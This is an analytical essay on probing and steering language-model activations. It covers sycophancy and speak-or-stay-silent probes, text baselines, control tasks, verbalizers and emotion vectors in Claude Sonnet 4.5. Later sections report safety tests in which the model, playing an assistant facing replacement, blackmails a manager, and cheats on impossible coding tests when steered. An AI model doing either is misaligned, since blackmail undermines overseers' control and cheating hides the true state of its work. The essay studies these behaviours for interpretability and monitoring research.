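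GPT-5-mini cut each reply down to the part that best showed whether the model had given in. GPT-5 then labelled the conversation as sycophantic, non-sycophantic or neither. A human annotator agreed with 88% of the labels on a sample of 100 conversations. For each model and type of claim, the researchers kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations of balanced length, and used 80% for training and 10% for testing. The probe used the activation at the end-of-reply token, while the TF-IDF classifier used the reply's words.

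| Model and type of claim | AUROC from text | AUROC of the probe | Lead of the probe | Largest change in sycophancy rate from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, factual | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 22 points |
| Llama, opinion | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 59 points |
| Gemma, factual | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 68 points |
| Gemma, opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 80 points |

(The paper gives the probe's lead in Gemma as 0.01 to 0.03. The leads in the table come from rounded figures.)

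Baez and colleagues acknowledge that the probe for Gemma may partly rely on surface features. They infer that the activations, particularly in Llama, contain at least some structure "not recoverable from text alone".

The probe's leads show that it captured something that a classifier trained on word counts from about 800 replies did not. They don't show that the probe read information missing from the text, because activations are a function of the tokens. GPT-5 derived every label in this dataset from the text. A second run of GPT-5 on the same transcripts would be a text-only classifier, and it would probably beat the probe unless its labels varied a lot between runs.

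The earlier conversation is probably one source of the probe's lead over the TF-IDF classifier. GPT-5 judged the whole exchange, and the activation at the end of the reply can reflect all of it, but the classifier had only the reply. A reply such as "Traditional painting deserves more respect" can give in to a user or contradict them, depending on what they said earlier. The missing context could also explain why the probe's lead is larger for opinions than for facts in both models, although two models are too few to be sure.

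Chance could also explain some of the leads. Each test set has about 100 conversations, and at that size an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03. The researchers averaged over five random splits, which might reduce the error to about 0.015. The lead of 0.08 is probably real, but the other three could be partly or entirely noise.

Even if the probe far outperformed a text-only classifier, that would not show that it measures a disposition, because it reads the activation after the model has finished the reply, and the label describes what the reply did. To study disposition, the researchers could take the activation just before the reply begins and test whether it predicts that the model will give in. Their dataset suits this test because the user's last message is a random stock phrase, which reveals almost nothing about what the model will do. A text-only classifier would have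 to rely on the claim and the first correction, for instance by learning that the model gives in more often on some topics.

The near tie in Gemma does not prove that the probe relies on wording either. In the paper's examples, Gemma opens with "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" when it changes its position and "Okay, I understand you disagree." when it keeps it. A probe that detected these openings and one that detected the change of position would therefore perform almost equally well.

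The steering results also show that the size of a probe's lead over text is a poor guide to a direction's effect on behaviour. On factual claims, steering changed Gemma's sycophancy rate by 68 points and Llama's by only 22, although the probe's lead was smaller in Gemma. However, the steering vectors are differences of mean activations rather than the probes' weights, and a vector that merely made the model more likely to begin with "You are absolutely right" might also raise the sycophancy rate.

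The paper's main conclusion also needs a text baseline. In Llama, the probe for factual sycophancy fell from 0.91 on factual claims to 0.61 on opinions, which Baez and colleagues take as evidence that the model represents the two types separately. But they report TF-IDF results only within each type. If Llama uses different words when it gives in on facts than when it gives in on opinions, a text-only classifier trained on facts would also lose accuracy on opinions, and the difference in wording could explain at least part of the probe's drop.

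### Deciding whether to speak

A label can also record what a model decides to do, rather than how a judge classifies its reply. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. It can decide immediately or write out its reasoning first. Mendi and Bent trained probes to predict the decision from activations before and after the reasoning.

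The conversations in which the assistant should speak often came from different sources than those in which it should stay silent, so a probe could have succeeded by telling the sources apart. The researchers therefore ran the probes within groups of similar conversations. They also selected the layer using only the training data, because picking the best of many layers on the test data would exaggerate the probe's accuracy.

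Before the reasoning, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.664 and the TF-IDF classifier 0.631, a difference within the uncertainty of either figure. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model forms its decision while it reasons.

But the text-only classifier received only the input conversation, not the reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the assistant should correct the deadline", either a probe or a word counter could get the decision from that sentence. Most of the probe's lead after reasoning may come from this extra text. A fair comparison would train the TF-IDF classifier on both the conversation and the reasoning.

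In another analysis, Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at the end of the reasoning may simply recover the explanation the model has just written. Their intermediate readings are consistent with this. The AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning and rose to 0.976 only at the end, where a written conclusion would normally come. These readings support the view that the decision becomes readable late, but they can't show whether the probe detects an internal commitment or a written verdict.

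The near tie before the reasoning could suggest that the prompt contains little information about the decision. The paper's reinforcement-learning experiments suggest otherwise. In the original setup, the model generated eight samples of reasoning for each prompt, and for about 15 prompts in 16 all eight samples received the same reward. Since the reward depends mainly on whether the decision is correct, they usually reached the same decision. The prompt therefore largely determines what the model will do, even though neither a linear probe nor a word counter can predict it well in advance. The most direct way to extract the answer is to run the model. (The near tie may also be specific to the short, reconstructed conversations in the main analysis. On full conversations, the probe did have a modest lead before the reasoning.)

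The probe's largest lead over the text-only classifier on equal text, 0.997 to 0.621, comes from a version of the model fine-tuned to decide without reasoning. The probe reads the activation just before the model prints its decision. The model computes its preference between the two possible tokens from weighted sums of the final-layer activation at that position, so a linear probe on a late layer can easily detect it. The probe does read the model's state, but only one step before the decision appears in the text. TF-IDF is also a weak baseline here, since another language model trained on the same decisions might predict many of them from the conversation.

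### Information beyond a baseline

All these comparisons depend on what counts as information. With no limit on computation, the text is always at least as informative as the activations. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) answer this objection to probing in *Conditional probing* with the example of an encrypted document. In principle, the encrypted version contains as much information about the document's topic as the plain version, but only the plain version is useful to someone without the key.

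They therefore measure the information that a chosen family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, can use. The family's remaining uncertainty about a label Y, given an input R, is

H(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ p(correct label) that any classifier in the family achieves from R

With a text baseline B and activations A, the usable information that the activations add is

I(A → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, A)

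For example, if the best text-only classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 on every example, its uncertainty is 0.32 bits. If adding the activations raises that probability to 0.9, the uncertainty falls to 0.15 bits, so the activations add 0.17 bits of information about the label.

To measure what activations add to the text, researchers train one classifier on text features alone and another on text features and activations together, then subtract the first result from the second. The sycophancy and *Why2Speak* comparisons instead test activations alone against text alone, which can hide that contribution. Suppose a text classifier gets 80 of 100 replies right and an activation classifier gets 75. If the activation classifier is right on many of the 20 replies the text classifier gets wrong, a joint classifier might get 90 right, 10 more than text alone. The near ties in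 Gemma could hide such a gain.

Hewitt and colleagues found a case where the result depends on the method. They measured how well linear classifiers could identify parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model, with fixed word vectors as the baseline. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, which suggests a clear loss between layers. The joint method gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so much of the apparent loss was of information that the words already supplied.

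*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) applies a similar idea to probes that separate deceptive from honest replies. It compares a monitor that has the probe's readings for each token with one that does not, and scores the probe by the improvement. It calls the improvements from existing probes "weak but encouraging". A capable monitor that reads the transcript is a much stronger baseline than TF-IDF, so a small improvement over it would be better evidence that the probe measures more than the text. The improvement could still come from the text if the probe's readings point the monitor to a passage it would otherwise have misjudged.

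A lead over text leaves another doubt, which is how much of the work the probe itself has done. A flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn almost any labelling of its inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by training the same probe on arbitrary labels. They assign each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. The probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label. They define

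selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on random labels. The gap between the two, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its accuracy on real parts of speech is much weaker evidence about the activations, because the network could memorise random labels almost as accurately.

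*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this construction because giving every word a fixed random label makes a trivial task, best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its method scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

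Shuffled labels are still useful for setting a realistic baseline. Mendi and Bent trained probes to distinguish five types of situation in which the assistant might speak. Chance is 0.20 in theory, but probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 0.29.

Controls for conversations should also account for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a similar problem because its positive examples were more common early in a chain of reasoning. It shuffled labels only among activations from the same position and found that the real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another. Shuffling labels within each turn would likewise show whether a per-turn readout merely tracks conversation length.

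None of these controls removes the influence of wording. A sycophancy probe could be highly selective and still depend entirely on the phrase "You're right", because the activations encode that phrase and the random labels are unrelated to it. Control tasks measure the probe's capacity to learn, so they can't replace a text-only classifier.

### Privileged information

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) defines privileged information as information about a model that can be learned by inspecting its internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting. The paper studies verbalizers, language models that receive another model's activations and answer questions about them. In one example from a common benchmark, the target model processes a text about the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's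 currency.

The researchers gave the same language model the original text instead of the activations. With Llama, the text alone gave an average accuracy of 0.64 over six tasks, while the two verbalization methods gave 0.64 and 0.38. With Ministral, the text gave 0.68 and the two methods gave 0.61 and 0.27. A verbalizer can therefore do well on this benchmark without using any information about the target model beyond the text that model was reading.

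Li and colleagues trained a target model on facts about invented people to separate its knowledge from that of the verbalizer, the model that interprets its activations. Verbalizers without this training got none of the facts right, although the target had learned them. When the researchers instead trained the verbalizer on the facts and not the target, the verbalizer answered 12 to 50% of the questions correctly, depending on the method and the type of fact. A powerful verbalizer can therefore answer from its own knowledge and make that knowledge look like the target's.

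They suggest testing verbalizers on inputs to which two models respond differently. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, apply a similar idea to probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Correctness depends partly on what the model knows, so a judge can't assign the label from the question alone. A probe's advantage over a text-only classifier is therefore more informative here than it is for sycophancy.

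Ashuach and colleagues compared a probe on a model's own activations with probes on other models' activations for the same question, including those of a text-embedding model. The probes on other models amount to text-only classifiers, because they have no access to the target model's activations, but they are much more capable than classifiers based on word counts. On the full test sets, probes on other language models matched the target model's own probe for two of three target models on factual questions and for all three in mathematics.

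*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result from language models fine-tuned on questions and the answers given to them. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct, even though Qwen2.5-72B does not share the weights of the model that produced them.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the full test sets hid a difference. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so activations that indicate whether Gemma knows an answer will usually also predict whether Llama does. The researchers then tested the unchanged probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still had none in mathematics.

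They attribute the factual advantage to memory. Whether a model has learned an obscure fact depends on the model, while the difficulty of a math problem can largely be judged from its text. The selection of questions may exaggerate the advantage, because whenever the two models disagree, a sign that Gemma knows the answer is misleading about Llama. Word counts could not have revealed this difference, because it appeared only when the comparison was with another language model and the two models' results diverged.

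## Emotion vectors on the user's turn and on the assistant's turn

Besides checking a readout against a text-only classifier, researchers can compare readings from different points in the same conversation. If a frightened user writes to an assistant that answers calmly, a score that tracks the user's words should differ from one that tracks the assistant's reply. Sofroniew and colleagues made this comparison in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using vectors for 171 emotions.

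### Building the vectors

The researchers started with a list of emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, for a total of 205,200 stories. The researchers told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations and dialogue.

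The researchers then ran the model on the stories and averaged the activations over each story's tokens from the 50th onwards, because the opening may not yet reveal the emotion. Most of their results use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The first version of a vector is

v = mean activation over one emotion's stories − mean activation over all emotions' stories

Every emotion has the same 100 topics, so the subtraction cancels most of the effect of topic. The correction for other confounds uses the principal components, u₁ to uₖ, that account for half of the variance in the model's activations on emotionally neutral dialogues. It removes the part of each vector that lies along them:

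cleaned v = v − (v·u₁)u₁ − … − (v·uₖ)uₖ

For example, if v is (2, −1, 2) and the only component is (0, 1, 0), the cleaned vector is (2, 0, 2), and the middle entry no longer affects the score. This cleaning works for features that vary in neutral text, such as the difference between code and prose. It removes little of the influence of emotional vocabulary, because the neutral dialogues contain hardly any.

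The ban on emotion words doesn't solve this problem either, because the stories still contain stock phrases. In two of the five sample stories for "nervous", a character wipes sweaty palms on their jeans, and the same gesture appears in the samples for "guilty" and "desperate".

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, estimates how much word choice contributes to the emotion vectors. The study rebuilt the 171 vectors in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using new stories written by Sonnet 4.5. In both models, the vectors vary most along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. This axis correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81 in Sonnet and 0.72 in Gemma. Vectors built from Gemma's static embeddings, the tokens' starting vectors before the first layer, already reached a correlation of 0.48. For the intensity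 of an emotion, the static embeddings reached only 0.18, compared with 0.67 two-thirds of the way through the model. Word choice therefore accounts for much of the separation between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, but much less of the separation between calm and agitated ones.

Scores at single tokens are harder to interpret, because a high score at one word is weak evidence that the emotion has anything to do with that word. Hollowell ran the vectors over 47,274 documents and found each vector's highest-scoring token. For 90 of the 171 vectors, it was a numeral, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word. Most of the top passages for "desperate" had no relevant emotional content, and the score peaked on words such as "didn't". However, the vectors did pick out emotional passages as a whole, and random directions peaked on uninformative tokens even more often.

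### Two positions in eight conversations

In most conversations, the user's emotion and the tone of a suitable reply are similar, so a high score could reflect either. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight prompts in which the two should differ. In one, the user has had chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing to worry about. In another, the user complains that the last response was useless. Each message ends with "What do you think?"

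The researchers read the emotion scores at the full stop near the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant". The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.11. The score for "loving" rose substantially at the colon in all eight conversations, whatever the user had expressed.

The colon is a good place for such a reading because it is the same token in every conversation, so the token itself can't explain why one prompt scores higher than another. The low correlation suggests that the model computes something different at the colon from what it computed while reading the user's message. The colon score still depends on the text, though, because the message is the only part of the conversation that varies.

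To find out what the emotion scores at the colon reflect, the researchers had the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the emotion scores over them. The scores at the colon predicted these averages better than the scores at the user's full stop did. The researchers conclude that the colon scores reflect an emotion prepared for the reply, and not only the user's emotion. The last column of the table gives the uncertainty if each of the eight prompts counts as one observation.

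| Positions compared | Correlation | 95% interval with eight observations |
|---|---|---|
| User's full stop and Assistant colon | 0.11 | −0.64 to 0.76 |
| Assistant colon and reply | 0.87 | 0.43 to 0.98 |
| User's full stop and reply | 0.59 | −0.20 to 0.91 |

These intervals are probably too wide, because the correlations appear to pool several emotion scores for each prompt. But scores from the same prompt are not independent, so the real uncertainty lies between these intervals and the much narrower ones we would get by treating every score as independent. Eight prompts are too few to establish that the colon is a better predictor than the full stop.

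Pooling emotions can also inflate a correlation. If "loving" scores high at every colon and in every reply, and "hostile" scores low in both, the pooled correlation will be high even if neither reading distinguishes one prompt from another. Hollowell found large baseline differences of this kind among the Gemma vectors. At the last token of 12 user messages, the right emotion never had the highest raw score. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average over the 12 messages, the right emotion was among the top 15 every time. Hollowell made this correction only after the strict test had failed, and doesn't count the result as a finding. In Sonnet, the correlation of 0.11 is evidence against baselines that are the same at every position, but not against baselines specific to the assistant's turn. With more prompts, correlating the scores separately for each emotion would settle the question.

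The three correlations are also hard to reconcile. If they came from the same data points, a regression on the scores at the full stop and the colon would explain at least 98.7% of the variance in the reply's scores, even allowing for rounding. Scores from twenty sampled tokens are unlikely to be that predictable. The researchers may have computed the 0.11 over a different set of emotions than the other two figures, and if so, comparing it directly with them is not very informative.

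Another problem is that the correlation of 0.87 is between two probe scores, the readout at the colon and the same readout a few tokens later. If the "loving" vector also responds to the style of advice, for example, a reply that gives advice could score high at both points without being affectionate. A judge who rated the emotional tone of the replies without seeing the activations would provide an independent outcome. Even perfect predictions of tone would capture only a small part of the model's disposition, since a warm reply to the user with chest pains might not urge them to see a doctor.

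### Present speaker and other speaker

The eight prompts show that the scores can change when the turn changes. They don't show whether the model has separate representations for the user's emotion and the assistant's. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with an emotion assigned at random to each. An excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. The researchers then built four vectors for every emotion, which fall into two kinds:

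| | Read on the human's turns | Read on the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker vectors for an emotion were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker vectors. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity close to 0). So a researcher can take both readings at the same token, and a change along one direction does not automatically change the other score.

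The researchers obtained nearly the same vectors when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither kind is specific to the Assistant. The model seems to represent the emotion of whoever is speaking and of whoever they are speaking to, and to reuse these representations for any pair of characters. The researchers found no representation specific to the Assistant, but they can't rule one out.

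The original vectors from the stories are closer to the present-speaker kind, so on the assistant's turn they can reflect the emotions of a character the assistant is voicing. In one conversation, a user asked for a monologue by a fictional AI that develops goals of its own. The "guilty" score was high throughout the monologue and highest where the character admits that it no longer simply carries out its purpose. The guilt was the character's, since the assistant was doing what the user had asked.

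The other-speaker vectors are somewhat harder to explain by wording alone. The instructions for the dialogues asked for emotions that are evident in word choice, so a present-speaker vector, which comes from the words of the person who has the emotion, could simply track those words. An other-speaker vector comes from someone else's words, written to express a different, randomly chosen emotion. Wording could still be part of the explanation, because people respond to each other. For example, an assistant may apologise to an angry human, so apologetic words can indicate the human's anger.

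The researchers infer that the other-speaker vectors partly encode how the present speaker might react. The present-speaker vectors closest to the vector for "the other speaker is angry" are "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36. When the researchers steered with other-speaker vectors while the model answered the message "Hi, Claude.", the vector for an angry speaker led to an apology and the one for a frightened speaker led to reassurance. A high score for "the user is angry" may therefore mean that the model is representing an angry user, preparing a placating reply, or both.

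### The search for a lasting emotion

If a model had something like a mood, a probe should detect it throughout a conversation, including while the model talks about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a state using dialogues that begin with a description of one speaker's emotion. What the speaker then says relates to that emotion in one of five ways. The researchers trained one logistic regression probe on all five kinds of dialogue to identify which of 15 emotions the speaker had, and tested it on a held-out 10% of the dialogues. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

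| What the speaker does | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 0.713 |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 0.760 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Writes a story about characters with another emotion | 0.760 |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 0.826 |

The probe's score of 0.760 on hidden emotions may not reflect a state beneath the text, because the opening description names the emotion and attention can retrieve it from there at any later token. A text-only classifier given the description could also do very well by looking for the emotion word. The probe was slightly more accurate on hidden emotions than on expressed ones, which suggests that it relied on something other than the expression.

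The words of the dialogue may also have helped. For four of the five kinds, a language model wrote the description and the dialogue together, so the hidden emotion could have influenced the dialogue despite instructions to leave no hints of it. For the fifth, neutral topics, the researchers used existing dialogues without emotional content and had the model write only the description. Accuracy on this test, the cleanest of the five, fell to 0.386, which is still almost six times chance, so information about the emotion reaches later tokens. That information may not amount to a mood, since the model might carry forward a person's profession in the same way.

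The researchers then ran the probe over a large collection of ordinary documents. The scores were very low overall, and even the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotion. They conclude that the probe may have learned quirks of its training data. The 10% test set couldn't reveal this, because its dialogues came from the same prompts as the training data and would share the same quirks.

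They also averaged activations over the hidden-emotion dialogues to build a vector for each concealed emotion. In one dialogue, a man who desperately needed a promotion calmly tells a colleague that the successful candidate will do well. Although the dialogues were labeled with the hidden emotion, the vectors captured the act of hiding it. They scored high on denials, such as people saying that they are not angry. Steering with the vector for concealed sadness changed the reply of a character who had just lost his grandmother from "I just feel so lost without her" to "I'm fine." The researchers therefore call them "emotion deflection" vectors.

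The researchers call their main emotion representations "local" because, in these results, the scores follow the emotion that matters for the current or next few words. When the assistant writes a story, the scores follow the character's emotion and may return to the assistant's own at the end. A person who has received terrible news, by contrast, stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) makes a related objection to the researchers' term "functional emotions". It argues that the representations modulate the model's output but don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in biological systems.

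Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a transformer may not need a persistent signal, because it can look up an earlier passage whenever the emotion becomes relevant. A lasting state could be stored in the information that attention retrieves from earlier tokens, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. So even if a per-turn curve returns to baseline, the earlier emotion may still be influencing the model. Several high scores in a row also don't show a continuous state, because the model may be retrieving the same emotion afresh each time.

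### "Desperate" scores before blackmail

The researchers' best evidence on disposition comes from a test in which the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's emails. Alex learns that a manager plans to restrict or replace it and that the manager is having an affair. In some replies, Alex uses the affair to blackmail the manager. The researchers tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

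They wrote six versions of the prompt and generated 50 replies to each. They measured the "desperate" and "calm" scores on the prompt, at the Assistant colon and on a fixed opening marker for the model's reasoning. All three positions come before the model has written anything of its own, so the scores are the same for all 50 replies to a prompt, and the words of the blackmail can't have influenced them. At each position, prompts that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" scores and lower "calm" scores.

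This avoids a problem with the sycophancy probes, which were applied to replies the model had already finished. But it leaves only six observations, one for each prompt, so a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The scores are also the same for every reply to a given prompt, so they can't explain why the model blackmails in one reply and not in another.

The prompts also differ in their text, so a version with a closer deadline or a more final threat might raise both the "desperate" score and the rate of blackmail, even if the model made no use of what the score measures. Some of the desperation in the prompt comes from people other than Alex. In the transcript that the researchers examine in detail, the score rose dramatically on an email in which the manager begs a colleague to keep the affair private. An average over the whole prompt would include this email.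 The score at the colon is less affected by it, though attention could still carry information from the email forward.

A simple check would be to ask people, or another language model, to rate how desperate Alex's situation is in each version. If the ratings predicted blackmail as well as the scores did, the readout would add nothing to a careful reading of the prompt.

### What steering adds

In a scenario in which Alex is about to lose its job to a new AI system, the unsteered model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. (A summary on Anthropic's website attributes this figure to a suite of scenarios, but Sofroniew and colleagues give it for this one in the paper.) The researchers then added or subtracted a vector with 5% of the average length of an activation:

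| Steering at strength 0.05 | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The effects are large and run in the expected directions. They are also specific, since steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, which wouldn't happen if steering merely disturbed the activations or caused a general shift towards negative emotion. The blackmail rate can still understate bad behaviour. With strong steering away from "calm", the model often exposed the affair to the entire company, which didn't count as blackmail.

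On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, changing the steering strength along the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one steered transcript, the model cheated with no visible sign of desperation in its reasoning. Steering may have created a state that the text doesn't reveal, because it adds a vector to activations that are otherwise a function of the tokens. In an unsteered run, whatever produces a high "desperate" score is somewhere in the transcript, even if it isn't emotional language.

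These experiments show that steering along the direction can change behaviour, but the unsteered score measures a disposition only if the smaller differences that arise naturally also affect behaviour. Suppose that one prompt has a "desperate" score 0.02 higher than another and leads to blackmail in 40% of replies instead of 10%. Researchers could subtract 0.02 from the score while the model answers the first prompt. If the blackmail rate fell to 10%, the difference in score would explain the difference in behaviour. If it stayed at 40%, the higher score would be a by-product of the text that led to the blackmail. Subtracting a larger amount and reaching 0% wouldn't distinguish between these cases, because it may push the score below any that occurs naturally.

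An experiment on preferences comes closer to linking natural scores with behaviour. The researchers asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, such as formatting data into tables or helping someone defraud elderly people, and ranked the activities by its choices. An activity's rank correlated with the "blissful" score on the words describing it (r = 0.71) and with the "hostile" score (r = −0.74). They then steered the model with 35 emotion vectors while it read half of the activities. The better an emotion's natural score had predicted the model's preferences, the more steering with its vector shifted them (r = 0.85).

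This is good evidence that the vectors which predict preferences can also change them. But the steering strength was 0.5, much higher than in the blackmail test. The natural "blissful" scores ranged only from −0.019 to 0.038, so if the two scales are comparable, the intervention was nearly nine times as large as the whole range.

The model's descriptions of the activities also suggest that steering changed how it read the text. When steered along "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, it called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". A model that misreads fraud as something pleasant may choose it without becoming more willing to commit fraud. Steering along a direction can therefore change behaviour even if the direction represents the content of the text, so a successful steering experiment isn't by itself evidence that the direction represents a disposition rather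 than content.

### What separate turns rule out

Emotion scores on the user's and assistant's turns count against the simplest account, in which the user's emotional words raise a score and it stays high until the assistant replies. If that were right, the score would be similar at the full stop ending the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant". The account also doesn't easily explain "calm", which in one transcript was inactive on a user's frantic message but scored high at the colon and in the assistant's level-headed reply.

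The colon score could still represent the tone of the coming reply, an emotion the model attributes to the assistant, a tendency to act in a certain way, or the kind of situation the assistant is in. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises the last possibility in its title. All four depend on the user's message and can change when the speaker changes. Telling them apart requires changing the text within a turn, as the researchers did in their tests with altered doses, shared endings and negated emotions.

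The difference matters if developers use the scores for monitoring. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that strong activation of the "desperate" vector during deployment could trigger extra scrutiny or human review. In one of their transcripts, a user says they plan to kill themselves that night. The "desperate" score is extremely high on the user's message and stays high while the assistant urges the user to call a crisis line. A monitor that used only the scores from the assistant's turn would still flag the conversation, although the assistant is responding as it should.

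## Changing the meaning while keeping the words, and the reverse

Sofroniew and colleagues' comparison of turns shows that an emotion score can change when the speaker changes, but the words change too. Researchers can separate words from meaning within a single message by using paraphrases and minimal pairs. Minimal pairs are texts with almost the same tokens but different meanings, such as "She missed her train" and "She missed her son". A score that measures meaning should change across a minimal pair and stay the same across paraphrases.

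Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, combined the two controls by measuring how similarly a model's neurons respond to two sentences that share a word, a meaning, both or neither. Two sentences that use "bank", one about loans and one about a river, share only the word, while two that use synonyms share only the meaning. In nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared word made the responses more alike than a shared meaning did. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the gap between these two effects shrank with depth from 0.74 to 0.29, on a scale where 1 is the difference between sharing both and sharing neither. They measured single neurons at the word itself, and a direction that combines thousands of dimensions may depend less on word form. The results are still a reason to check for effects of wording at every layer, and to expect smaller effects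 in late layers.

### One changed digit

In one minimal pair used with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a user says they feel great, have taken some Tylenol (paracetamol) and are free of pain, and asks for help getting more. The two prompts differ in one digit of the dose, which is a safe 1,000 mg in one and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other. At that digit, the "terrified" score shows no clear difference in early layers. In late layers the score is higher for the dangerous dose, and the difference is largest at the colon after "Assistant".

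Neither emotional vocabulary nor the user's expressed mood can explain the difference in score, because the emotional words are the same in both prompts and the user is cheerful in both. A detector for large numbers could explain it, but researchers can rule that out with prompts in which a larger number is harmless, such as 8,000 steps on a walk. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the score reflects the model's assessment of the situation.

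Another pair of prompts differs in one emotional word, followed by an identical sentence. The user says that things in their marriage have been really "hard" or "good" lately, then adds that they are throwing a big anniversary party with friends and live music. In early layers, the "happy" score differs most at "hard" and "good" and hardly at all in the sentence about the party. In late layers, a difference persists through that sentence and is pronounced at the colon.

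A detector that responds only to the current word would give the identical sentence the same scores both times. The activations will differ somewhat anyway, because attention brings in the earlier words. The evidence against a word detector is that the activations differ along the "happy" vector, in the direction the meaning predicts.

A cleverer word detector would survive this pair. It would keep a running tally of pleasant and unpleasant words, so "good" would still raise the score several words later. The researchers' test of negation makes a tally less plausible. At the emotion word, early layers responded much the same to "feeling" and "not feeling", but by the late layers the score for the negated version had dropped to near zero. A tally could reproduce this only if "not" subtracted almost exactly what the emotion word added. (At "now", the last word of the statement, the two versions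 already differed in early layers, so the layers don't divide neatly into words and meaning.)

The best evidence against a tally of emotion words comes from 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions and a later statement refers back to both. When "her" referred to a calm friend, the "calm" score was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the score for the other person's emotion stayed low. Both emotion words come before both references, so a tally would give the same scores at each reference.

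The layer-by-layer results for the dose and the party each come from a single pair of prompts, so they show that the score can follow meaning but not how often it does. The vectors that Hollowell rebuilt in Gemma give broader but weaker evidence. In documents that contained a vector's own emotion word, the score peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. The vectors evidently don't work by detecting those words, but a peak on a comma or a function word doesn't show that the score follows meaning either.

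### Emotion without emotion words

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) uses a larger set of texts without emotion words. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that each convey one of eight emotions through events and behaviour alone. In one scene of grief, a kitchen table is set for two as usual, but one plate is untouched, and a photo and a small urn stand opposite. Each emotion appears in three kinds of situation. Grief, for example, follows a death, the ruin of a career or the end of a relationship. Another 96 scenes cover the same topics without emotional content. For comparison, Keeman also used 80 crowdsourced texts with explicit emotion words such as "devastated".

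The study used base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. It tested whether linear probes could distinguish emotional vignettes from neutral scenes and identify the emotion. The table gives the best AUROC over all layers.

| Model | Emotional or neutral, without emotion words | Which emotion, with emotion words | Which emotion, without emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
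| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.987 |

Probes could detect emotion almost perfectly without emotion words, and they reached this level within the first 9 to 38% of the layers. Naming the emotion was somewhat harder without the words, especially in the smallest models. (Keeman compares the naming scores with a chance level of 12.5%, but that is chance for accuracy with eight options, not for AUROC.)

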